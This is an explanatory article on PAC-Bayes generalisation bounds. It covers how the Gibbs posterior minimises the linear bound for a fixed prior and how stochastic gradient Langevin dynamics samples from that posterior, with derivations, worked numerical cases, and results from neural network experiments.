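# Gibbs posteriors and PAC-Bayes bounds: when noisy training samples the bound-minimising distribution over weights

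## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and what are its prior and posterior?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on how often a trained predictor will err on new data. It covers predictors that draw their parameters from a probability distribution instead of using one fixed setting. The limit combines the distribution's average error on the training examples with a penalty for differing from a reference distribution, which must be chosen before looking at those examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the training data. For a fixed reference distribution, the Gibbs posterior minimises the limit, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise draws approximately from that posterior.

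John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson began this work in 1997 with a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator, and David McAllester's 1999 paper gave bounds of the kind described here. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits Olivier Catoni with later proving the first "oracle" bounds, which compare a method's error with that of the best available predictor instead of with its own training error. Catoni subtitled his 2007 monograph *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*, and the field still uses the terms "temperature" and "free energy".

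### Losses, distributions and the divergence between them

A model with weight vector θ is trained on n labelled examples drawn independently from one source. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1; in classification it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training loss L̂(θ) is the average loss on the n examples, and the expected loss L(θ) is the average on fresh data from the same source. Only the training loss is observable, and the difference L(θ) − L̂(θ) is the generalisation gap. Every bound below assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same source, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. The bounds also need the loss to have an upper limit. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which has none, so the guarantees usually concern the error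 rate.

A randomised predictor is a distribution ρ over weights. For each new input, it draws a fresh θ from ρ and predicts with it. Its expected loss L(ρ) is the average of L(θ) under ρ, and its training loss L̂(ρ) is the average of L̂(θ). A bound on L(ρ) therefore limits the average loss over draws, and an individual draw may do worse. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) gives a bound for a single draw alongside the averaged form.

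A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions, a prior π and a posterior ρ. The prior is a reference distribution that, in a standard bound, must be chosen without looking at the training sample. The posterior is any distribution chosen afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the evidence and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs" (van Erven, 2014, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*), and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. A poorly chosen prior makes the penalty large, but the bound still holds. In practice, π is often a Gaussian centred on the random weights from which training started, even though nobody believes those weights are good.

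The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(ρ‖π) = average under ρ of log[ρ(θ)/π(θ)]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. If π spreads its probability evenly over M settings and ρ puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is log M. If ρ is π restricted to a region that holds a fraction p of the prior's probability, the divergence is log(1/p). A divergence of 5,000 nats then corresponds to a region with prior probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is not unusual for a neural network. For example, if π is uniform over a box in 500,000 dimensions, shrinking the range of every weight by one per cent gives a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

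Under a continuous prior, any exact setting of the weights has probability zero. A posterior concentrated on one trained network therefore has infinite divergence from the prior, which makes the bound infinite too. So the theory uses posteriors spread over many settings of the weights, and its guarantees do not automatically apply to the single network that ordinary training returns.

### "With probability 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once"

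Suppose someone fixes a single θ and only then collects the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers to the draw of the sample: over many repetitions with new samples, the inequality would fail in at most a fraction δ of them. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the added term is only 0.005.

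Training breaks the premise because it picks θ for its low loss on this sample. For a finite list of M candidates, the union bound handles this by replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). The inequality then holds for all M candidates simultaneously, and so for whichever one training selects. Van Erven's subtitle describes PAC-Bayes as "A Continuous Union Bound" because it extends this approach to infinitely many settings of θ, with KL(ρ‖π) in place of log M.

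One must fix π and δ before seeing the sample, but can choose ρ afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the inequality holds for every ρ simultaneously, so one can use the data to search for the ρ with the smallest bound. If one could also choose π after seeing the sample, one could set it equal to ρ. The divergence would then be zero, and the formula would give a nearly zero gap even for a predictor that had memorised its data. Priors learned from the data therefore need additional theory.

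### Three bounds

The three inequalities below differ in how they convert the divergence into a bound on the loss. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all ρ at once.

The linear bound, which Alquier takes essentially from a preprint by Catoni, has a free parameter β > 0 that one must fix in advance:

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + β/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)]/β

A large β shrinks the divergence term but increases β/(8n). The best value is β = √(8n[KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)]), which depends on a divergence that is unknown in advance. With n = 60,000, KL = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the best β is about 49,000 and the two added terms come to 0.20. With β = 10,000 they come to 0.52. One can try several values of β on a grid, which adds the logarithm of the grid's size to the divergence. The term β/(8n) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable loss possible, 0 or 1 with equal chance,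 so the linear bound is tightest for error rates near one half and a well-guessed β. For fixed β, the bound is a weighted sum of the training loss and the divergence, plus a constant, so it can be minimised exactly over ρ.

McAllester's square-root bound has no β:

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √([KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2)·log n + 8]/(2n − 1))

Up to constants and logarithmic terms, this is what the linear bound would give if one could choose the best β for each ρ. It too is tightest at error rates near one half and loose near zero.

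Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note that first circulated in 2004, sharpened an earlier result of John Langford and Matthias Seeger. Maurer's bound limits a divergence between the two error rates instead of their difference. Write kl(q‖p) for the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

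Then, for n ≥ 8,

kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ)]/n

If c is the right-hand side of Maurer's bound, the limit on the expected loss is the largest p for which kl(L̂(ρ)‖p) ≤ c. There is no simple formula for this p, but a few steps of Newton's method find it. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns Maurer's bound into L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √(c/2), a version of the square-root bound with better constants.

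That last step loosens the bound considerably when the training loss is small, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. At a training loss of zero, Maurer's bound is roughly c, while the square-root form gives √(c/2). For c = 0.083, the two limits are 0.08 and 0.20. At a training loss of 0.4, they nearly agree, at 0.602 and 0.604. Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so Maurer's bound is the better choice for them.

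### A worked case

Take 60,000 training examples, a posterior with training error 0.03 and a divergence of 5,000 nats from the prior, and δ = 0.05. The logarithmic term is log(2√60,000/0.05) ≈ 9.2, so

c = (5,000 + 9.2)/60,000 ≈ 0.0835

and the largest p with kl(0.03‖p) ≤ 0.0835 is about 0.154. With 95% confidence over the draw of the sample, the randomised predictor errs on at most 15.4% of new examples. The confidence level hardly matters at this scale: demanding a failure probability of one in a million would add 11 nats to the 5,000 and leave the limit at 0.154. The divergence does nearly all the work, and the table follows it upwards with everything else held constant.

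| KL(ρ‖π) in nats | Maurer's bound | Square-root form, L̂(ρ) + √(c/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.122 |
| 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.234 |
| 10,000 | 0.233 | 0.319 |
| 20,000 | 0.363 | 0.438 |
| 33,500 | 0.500 | 0.558 |

Around 5,000 nats, each further thousand raises the limit on the error rate by a little under two percentage points. The limit reaches one half at 33,500 nats, or 0.56 nats per example. A coin toss does as well when there are two equally common classes, so the bound is then vacuous, meaning that it is true but adds nothing to what we already knew. A limit of 1 or more is vacuous for any problem.

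The figures in the worked case are close to those of a real network. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then fitted a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. The randomised predictor had a training error of 0.028 and a divergence of 5,144 nats, which gave a bound of 0.161 on its true error. This was almost five times its error on held-out images, 0.034, but it was among the first informative bounds for a network with far more parameters than examples.

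### Why counting parameters fails, and the random-label test

Older theory bounds the generalisation gap using the capacity of the whole model class, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the central result is that training error is a uniformly reliable guide to expected error across a class exactly when the class has finite capacity, and the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, so the guarantee is informative only with about as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many for MNIST.

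Alquier gives an example with a finite number of possible networks. A network with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and weights restricted to +1 or −1 can take 2^1,000,100 forms. If it fits 10,000 examples perfectly, the union bound limits its error rate to about 5.9. Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from the formula given, but both figures are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A million examples would lower the bound to 0.59, still above the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

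Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the difficulty in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result without retuning them. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters could fit either the random labels or the true ones perfectly. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels without explicit regularisation, and 10%, which is chance level, after training on random labels.

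Architecture, sample size and training error were the same in both runs. Any valid bound that depends only on these must give the same value for both, and that value must be at least 0.9 to cover the run with random labels. Such a bound cannot show that the other network learned anything. A useful bound for these networks must include a quantity that changes with the labels.

The same experiment can also test bounds. When labels are drawn at random from two balanced classes, every predictor has a true error of exactly one half. A valid bound must therefore be at least one half, except on a fraction δ of samples, so a lower value suggests an error in the calculation or a broken assumption. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, used random labels this way to check bounds that relied on approximate sampling, and found no violations.

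Their earlier MNIST study also showed how the divergence affects the bound, by comparing random labels with true ones on networks with the same layout of 600 hidden units and almost the same number of parameters. On random labels, the optimised posterior reached a training error of 0.112, but its divergence was 201,131 nats, about forty times the figure for true labels. The square-root penalty alone was 1.352, so the bound was vacuous, as it had to be for random labels.

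## Why does the Gibbs posterior minimise the bound when the prior is fixed?

Dziugaite and Roy found their posterior by a numerical search among Gaussians. For the linear bound, with π and β fixed in advance, an exact answer exists among all distributions. The terms β/(8n) and log(1/δ)/β are the same for every posterior, so minimising the bound means minimising

L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β

The factor 1/β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the training error. At β = 10,000, increasing the divergence from the prior by 100 nats lowers the bound only if the training error falls by more than one percentage point.

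The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by the exponential of minus the scaled training loss:

Gibbs(θ) = π(θ)·exp(−βL̂(θ))/Z, where Z = average under π of exp(−βL̂(θ))

Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For a loss between 0 and 1, Z lies between e^(−β) and 1, so the division is always possible.

### The identity behind the result

Take any posterior ρ that has a density relative to the prior. The definition of the Gibbs posterior gives, for each θ,

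log[ρ(θ)/Gibbs(θ)] = log[ρ(θ)/π(θ)] + βL̂(θ) + log Z

Averaging both sides under ρ turns the two log-ratios into KL divergences:

KL(ρ‖Gibbs) = KL(ρ‖π) + βL̂(ρ) + log Z

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β = −(1/β)·log Z + KL(ρ‖Gibbs)/β

The left side is the quantity to minimise. On the right, only the last term, KL(ρ‖Gibbs)/β, depends on ρ. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 implies that the average of log[Gibbs(θ)/ρ(θ)] under ρ, which equals −KL(ρ‖Gibbs), is at most zero. The term is zero only when ρ is the Gibbs posterior, which is therefore the unique minimiser. The minimum is −(1/β)·log Z, and any other posterior gives a value that is larger by exactly KL(ρ‖Gibbs)/β.

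Physicists call the minimum a free energy, meaning energy minus temperature times entropy. Here the energy is the training loss, the temperature is 1/β, and the entropy is the negative of the divergence from the prior.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of the training loss, which may have any number of separate minima. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, gives a careful proof that the underlying formula holds whenever the function in the exponent is bounded above. For a non-negative loss, −βL̂(θ) never exceeds zero, so the formula holds for cross-entropy too, even though the linear bound does not. Holland also replaces the average training loss with an estimate less sensitive to extreme values, and the minimiser is again a Gibbs posterior, with the new estimate in the exponent.

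### Four classifiers

Suppose there are four classifiers, with training errors 0.10, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.50, a uniform prior and β = 100. The exponentials are e⁻¹⁰, e⁻¹², e⁻³⁰ and e⁻⁵⁰. After normalisation, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12 for the two best classifiers and less than 10⁻⁸ for the others. The partition function is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a free energy of 0.1126.

| Posterior | Training error | KL from prior (nats) | L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β | Excess over the minimum |
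|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | 0.1024 | 1.021 | 0.1126 | 0 |
| All mass on the best classifier | 0.1000 | 1.386 | 0.1139 | 0.0013 |
| Half each on the two best | 0.1100 | 0.693 | 0.1169 | 0.0043 |
| All mass on the second best | 0.1200 | 1.386 | 0.1339 | 0.0213 |
| The prior itself | 0.2550 | 0 | 0.2550 | 0.1424 |

Moving 12% of the mass from the best classifier to the second best raises the training error by 0.0024. It also reduces the divergence from the prior by 0.365 nats, which lowers the divergence term by 0.0037 at β = 100, so the bound falls by 0.0013 overall. The formula for the excess over the minimum bound gives the same figure. The divergence of the point mass from the Gibbs posterior is log(1/0.88), or 0.127 nats, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0013.

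If two classifiers have equal prior probability and their training errors differ by 1/β, the one with the lower error gets e times the weight of the other. At β = 10 the four weights would be about 0.51, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.01, while at β = 1,000 the best classifier would get almost all the weight. *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (Sahu and Hemachandra, 2019) studies finite sets like this one at β = n, where each additional training mistake divides a classifier's weight by e. A classifier's weight is zero only if its prior probability was zero.

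Because the minimum is over all distributions, it is at least as low as the value for the best single classifier. Alquier works out a case with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a lowest observed error of 0.26. With a uniform prior and the best β, which is about 247, the Gibbs posterior's expected error is below 0.322 with 95% confidence. The ordinary union bound gives the same limit for the single best classifier, so the Gibbs posterior gains little at this scale. Unlike the union bound, though, it still works when the set of classifiers is continuous.

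### What an approximate posterior costs

Nobody can write down a neural network's Gibbs posterior in a usable form, so practitioners approximate it. If the approximation is k nats from the Gibbs posterior in KL divergence, its linear bound is higher by k/β. At β = 49,000, the best value in the earlier example with 60,000 images, 500 nats would add about 0.01 to the bound on the error rate.

The direction of the divergence matters, and here it is KL(ρ‖Gibbs), not KL(Gibbs‖ρ). Suppose ρ is the Gibbs posterior restricted to a region that holds one millionth of its probability. The divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which raises the bound 0.0014 above its minimum at β = 10,000. So ρ can miss nearly all of the good regions with little effect on the bound, provided it has the right shape within the region it covers. Getting the shape slightly wrong can raise the bound much more in high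 dimensions. If the Gibbs posterior were a Gaussian over 471,000 independent weights, and ρ had the same centre but standard deviations 10% too large, the divergence would be about 4,560 nats, which would raise the bound by 0.09 at β = 49,000.

One common approximation restricts ρ to Gaussians and minimises the same objective. By the identity, this finds the Gaussian with the smallest KL(ρ‖Gibbs), which statisticians call a variational approximation.

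### The same formula proves the linear bound

The identity holds with any bounded function h(θ) in place of −βL̂(θ), and then reads

log(average under π of exp h) = maximum over ρ of {average of h under ρ − KL(ρ‖π)}

According to Alquier, Solomon Kullback already knew this result for finite sets, and Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general case. The formula is named after Donsker and Varadhan, and it is also the main step in proving the linear bound.

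Start with one fixed θ. Hoeffding's lemma limits the average exponential of a bounded random quantity. Applied to n independent losses between 0 and 1, it gives

average over samples of exp(β[L(θ) − L̂(θ)]) ≤ exp(β²/(8n))

This holds for every θ, so it also holds after averaging over θ drawn from π. Since π does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places:

average over samples of {average under π of exp(β[L(θ) − L̂(θ)])} ≤ exp(β²/(8n))

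Now apply the variational formula to the inner average, with h = β(L − L̂). For each sample, the logarithm of that average is the largest value over ρ of

β[L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)] − KL(ρ‖π)

Call this largest value A. The last inequality then states that exp(A − β²/(8n)) averages at most 1 over samples. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, A ≤ β²/(8n) + log(1/δ). Since A is a maximum, every ρ satisfies

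β[L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)] − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ β²/(8n) + log(1/δ)

Dividing by β gives the linear bound, which holds for all posteriors at once because the proof bounds the worst case. The worst-case posterior is a Gibbs distribution with density proportional to π(θ)·exp(β[L(θ) − L̂(θ)]), which shifts probability towards weights with a large generalisation gap.

van Erven gives a shorter proof that avoids the maximum. It rewrites the average under π as an average under the chosen posterior, correcting by the density ratio, and then moves the average inside the exponential with Jensen's inequality. Markov's inequality finishes the proof as before.

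Inserting the Gibbs posterior into the linear bound leaves a guarantee in which the data appear only through Z:

L(Gibbs) ≤ −(1/β)·log Z + β/(8n) + log(1/δ)/β

If the four classifiers had been tested on 1,000 examples, the bound at δ = 0.05 would be 0.1126 + 0.0125 + 0.0300, or 0.155. For a network, the hard part is estimating log Z.

### The square-root bound and Maurer's bound

At a fixed β, the Gibbs posterior also minimises a tighter bound than the linear one, given in Catoni's 2007 monograph. That bound is an increasing function of L̂(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)]/β, so it has the same minimiser as the linear bound. The square-root bound and Maurer's bound have no β, and the variational formula does not directly give their minimisers.

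They still lead to a Gibbs posterior. Suppose ρ has the same training loss as the Gibbs posterior at some β. Subtracting the identity for one from the identity for the other gives

KL(ρ‖π) = KL(Gibbs‖π) + KL(ρ‖Gibbs)

So among all distributions with the same training loss, the Gibbs posterior has the smallest divergence from the prior. As β rises from zero, its training loss falls continuously from the prior's average towards the lowest attainable value, so there is a Gibbs posterior for every level in between. Both bounds increase with training loss and with divergence, so it is enough to search over Gibbs posteriors, where the only unknown is β.

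For the version of the square-root bound that follows from Maurer's, the best β must satisfy

β = √(8n[KL(Gibbs‖π) + log(2√n/δ)])

The divergence on the right depends on β, so one has to solve the equation by repeated substitution or a similar method. For the four classifiers with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, starting from β = 100 gives 256, then 261, where β settles. At that value, the best classifier has a weight of 0.995.

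For Maurer's bound, write q for the training loss and p for the resulting limit on the expected loss. Differentiating the bound gives

β = n·log[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))]

which is n times the difference in log-odds between p and q. In the earlier worked case, with q = 0.03, p = 0.154 and n = 60,000, the formula gives about 106,000, more than twice the 49,000 that suits the square-root form. Being tighter at small training losses, Maurer's bound supports a closer fit to the data.

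A solution of such an equation need not be the overall minimum. Sahu and Hemachandra show that Maurer's bound is not a convex function of the posterior, although they observed only one local minimum for the square-root form. On nine standard datasets, they used each of several bounds to weight a collection of support vector machine classifiers trained with different regularisation strengths. Maurer's bound gave the tightest guarantees but took the most computation, and the linear bound's posterior was the easiest to obtain. On most datasets, all the resulting posteriors had test errors among the lowest 10%.

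### Choosing β after seeing the data

The proof of the linear bound fixes β at the first step. For each β, the inequality fails on a set of samples with total probability at most δ, and this set depends on β. Someone who chooses β after seeing the sample may pick a value for which the inequality fails on that sample.

The grid of candidate values described earlier avoids this but adds log K nats for K candidates, which is small if they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For n = 60,000, using the 12 powers of e between 1 and n adds 2.5 nats, whereas using every whole number up to n would add 11. With powers of e, the nearest candidate may be off by a factor of 1.65, which makes the two added terms of the bound up to 13% larger than necessary. Spacing the candidates by a factor of 1.1 adds 4.8 nats and reduces that excess to about 0.1%.

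Another option is to tune β on the training data and then certify the resulting posterior with Maurer's bound. That bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors, so it covers the Gibbs posterior at every value of β.

Alquier points out that β also determines the predictor here, whereas in a bound for a single trained classifier a poor choice of β only loosens the guarantee. If the bound is loose, the β that minimises it may therefore give a poor predictor.

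### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayes posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a likelihood p(y|x, θ), the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to label y for input x. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the observed labels and normalises the result. Let the loss be −log p(y|x, θ), which for a classifier is the cross-entropy. Summing it over the sample gives nL̂(θ), so exp(−nL̂(θ)) is the likelihood of all n labels. The Gibbs posterior therefore equals the Bayes posterior when β = n.

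The partition function becomes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. Bayesians use it to compare models because it rewards fit and penalises needless flexibility. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses the identity to show that maximising the marginal likelihood minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. The argument assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source, but not that any candidate model generated them.

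For β below n, the Gibbs posterior uses the likelihood raised to the power β/n. Wang and Yang (2026) identify this as a fractional posterior in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*.

The correspondence with Bayes' rule provides only limited guarantees. Because the negative log-likelihood is unbounded, Germain and colleagues either exclude weights that give extreme values or make assumptions about how rare those values are. If the loss has a range of width C, the term β/(8n) becomes βC²/(8n), which equals C²/8 at β = n regardless of the sample size. For a range of 10 nats, this is 12.5, which is larger than the range itself. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes that the bound does not converge at the setting that matches Bayes' rule.

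Marginal likelihood and the square-root bound can also rank models differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains that they measure fit in the same way but penalise the divergence differently. Per example, the penalty is KL/n in the marginal likelihood and roughly √(KL/(2n)) in the square-root bound. Suppose n = 60,000 and two models have bounded log-loss. The first has a training loss of 0.30 and a divergence of 1,000 nats, and the second has a training loss of 0.20 and a divergence of 6,000 nats. Adding KL/n to the training loss gives 0.317 for the first model and 0.300 for the second, so the second ranks higher by marginal likelihood. With the square-root penalty, the totals are 0.39 and 0.42, so the first ranks higher.

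### A smaller bound does not mean a smaller error

The Gibbs posterior minimises an upper bound, computed from one sample, on the expected loss. The expected loss is lowest for a distribution concentrated on the weights with the smallest L(θ), but nobody can identify those weights with certainty from the sample. If the second of the four classifiers were the best, the Gibbs posterior would still give it a probability of 0.12.

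Whether this difference disappears as data accumulate depends on β. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) analyses a rule that minimises n·H(L̂(ρ)) + λ·KL(ρ‖π), where H(q) = −q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q) is the binary entropy. The minimiser is again a Gibbs posterior with a β that depends on its own training loss. At λ = 1 the rule corresponds to a form of Bayesian prediction that estimates the rate of label noise from the data.

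Suppose that some distribution close to the prior has an expected error of 0.10. On the worst problems that Zhu and colleagues construct, the error of the λ = 1 rule approaches 0.28 as the sample grows. If λ increases with the sample size, ideally in proportion to √n, the error falls to 0.10 or below. The λ = 1 rule corresponds to β proportional to n, while the ideal choice of λ makes β proportional to √n. This is consistent with the linear bound, whose term β/(8n) vanishes for large samples only if β grows more slowly than n.

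Networks rarely train on the classification error, which creates a further mismatch. That error is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training uses a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. Noisy training then targets the surrogate's Gibbs posterior, which can differ considerably from that of the classification error. Suppose the best of the four classifiers makes a few very confident mistakes, so that its surrogate loss is 0.45 against 0.40 for the second best, and the other two score far worse. At β = 100, the surrogate's Gibbs posterior puts 99% of its mass on the second-best classifier. Using this posterior instead of the classification error's own raises the objective in the classification bound from 0.1126 to 0.1333.

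Dziugaite and Roy used a surrogate loss, the logistic loss divided by log 2, which is never smaller than the classification error. Substituting its training average into the linear bound for classification therefore gives a looser but valid bound. This holds even though the logistic loss has no maximum, because the proof applies Hoeffding's lemma only to the classification error. The surrogate's Gibbs posterior minimises this looser bound exactly. After training, one can replace the surrogate average with the measured classification error of the same posterior, which tightens the bound without lowering the confidence level.

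## How does stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics sample from the Gibbs posterior?

The Gibbs posterior is hard to use because its partition function Z is an average over every possible setting of the weights. The gradient of its log density, log π(θ) − βL̂(θ) − log Z, is much easier to compute because Z does not depend on θ and so disappears on differentiation. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) requires only this gradient and a supply of random numbers. Welling and Teh (2011) proposed it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* as a way to draw from a Bayes posterior using a small batch of examples at each step.

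### The update, term by term

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at zero that gives every weight an independent standard deviation σ. One step of the algorithm is

θ_new = θ − η∇L̂(θ) − ηθ/(βσ²) + √(2η/β)·ξ

The step size is η, and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh each time.

The term −η∇L̂(θ) is a gradient descent step on the training loss. The loss must be differentiable, so L̂ here is the smooth surrogate, and the target is the surrogate's Gibbs posterior. SGLD estimates the gradient from a random minibatch, so the estimate is noisy but correct on average. The same update with the full gradient is called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm.

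The term −ηθ/(βσ²) is weight decay and comes from the Gaussian prior. The prior's log-density is −‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so its gradient is −θ/σ². Dividing by β puts this gradient on the same scale as the loss gradient. If the prior is centred on the initial weights θ₀ instead of zero, the term becomes −η(θ − θ₀)/(βσ²) and pulls the weights towards θ₀.

The last term adds Gaussian noise with variance 2η/β to every weight. Without it, the update would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. Maurer and colleagues used σ = 5, a step size of 0.01 and values of β up to 64,000 in their MNIST experiments. At β = 500, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0063 and the decay coefficient 1/(βσ²) is 0.00008. At β = 64,000, the standard deviation is 0.00056 and the coefficient is 0.0000006.

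Welling and Teh wrote the update for the sum of the log-likelihoods, with injected noise of variance ε, which is the same algorithm with β = n and η = nε/2. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) also allows any differentiable function of the weights and the data in place of the training loss, and SGLD then targets the Gibbs distribution of that function.

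### Why the Gibbs posterior is stationary

The gradient term is proportional to η, but the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to √η. Over 1/η steps, the variances of the independent noise terms add up to 2/β whatever the step size. If η shrinks to zero while the total time t = kη over k steps stays fixed, the update therefore approaches a continuous process, the Langevin diffusion:

dθ = −∇U(θ)dt + √(2/β)·dB, where U(θ) = L̂(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2βσ²)

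B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian steps. U is the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty, and the Gibbs posterior is proportional to exp(−βU).

Each path of the diffusion is random, but the density ρ of θ over many independent runs changes in a predictable way. It follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·J, where J = −ρ∇U − (1/β)∇ρ

J is the flow of probability at each point. Its first part is the drift downhill on U, and its second part is the noise spreading probability from dense regions to sparse ones. The equation means that the density at a point falls when more probability flows out than in.

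If ρ is the Gibbs posterior, proportional to exp(−βU), the chain rule gives ∇ρ = −βρ∇U. The spreading term −(1/β)∇ρ then equals +ρ∇U, which cancels the drift, so J is zero everywhere and the density does not change. By the same calculation, noise with variance c per unit of time would give a stationary density proportional to exp(−2U/c), so c must be 2/β to match the Gibbs posterior.

Weight decay is essential when the weight space is unbounded. Without it, the candidate density would be exp(−βL̂), which for a loss between 0 and 1 never falls below e^(−β), so its integral is infinite and it cannot be a probability density. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* that with weight decay and a twice continuously differentiable loss, the stationary distribution exists and is unique. They also treat a uniform prior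 on a box, where the diffusion reflects off the walls and needs no weight decay. ReLU networks have kinks in their loss, so they do not strictly meet the smoothness condition.

### The diffusion as descent on the bound

Stationarity concerns only the distribution the process settles into. A stronger result describes the whole path. Write

F(ρ) = L̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/β

for the quantity that the Gibbs posterior minimises, which is the linear bound without its constant terms. Along the diffusion,

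dF/dt = −(average under ρ of ‖∇U + (1/β)∇log ρ‖²)

To derive this, we write the flow as J = −ρ∇(U + (1/β)log ρ). Up to a constant, the expression in brackets is the rate at which F changes when a little probability is added at θ. Multiplying it by ∂ρ/∂t and integrating by parts gives the squared gradient. The right side is never positive and is zero only at the Gibbs posterior.

This makes precise the claim that noisy training implicitly computes the bound-minimising distribution. In continuous time, F never increases as the distribution of the weights evolves, even though the algorithm never evaluates a KL divergence or a partition function. By the identity in the previous section, F exceeds its minimum by KL(ρ‖Gibbs)/β, so KL(ρ‖Gibbs) never increases either.

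The training loss on its own can rise. For example, if every run starts very close to the best weights, the noise spreads the runs out and raises their average training loss, but the divergence from the prior falls by more than enough to compensate.

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that the diffusion follows the direction of steepest descent on F. Steepest descent requires a notion of distance between distributions, and theirs is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They construct a sequence of distributions in which each new ρ minimises

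½·(Wasserstein distance from the previous distribution)² + s·F(ρ)

for a small time step s. As s shrinks, the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. Ordinary gradient descent has a close relative of the same form, with a point in place of ρ and Euclidean distance in place of Wasserstein distance.

The connection between Langevin noise and the entropy term in F depends on using the Wasserstein distance. Jordan and colleagues point out that the heat equation, which describes noise with no drift, is steepest descent on the negative entropy under this distance, but on a different quantity under the usual squared-difference distance between functions.

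### One run gives one draw

A run of SGLD ends with a single weight vector. ρ is the distribution of that vector over many runs with different starting points, minibatches and noise, so it cannot be determined from one run. To use the randomised predictor exactly as a PAC-Bayes bound defines it, one would need a separate run for every input.

Collecting many weight vectors from one long run takes less computation, but the vectors are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number from separate runs. Welling and Teh decrease the step size during training and weight each vector by its step size when averaging, because the process moves less in a small step. Maurer and colleagues estimate the mean loss under the stationary distribution with a running average of the loss along the path. They stop when a slower running average no longer falls, since they know of no sufficient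 test for convergence.

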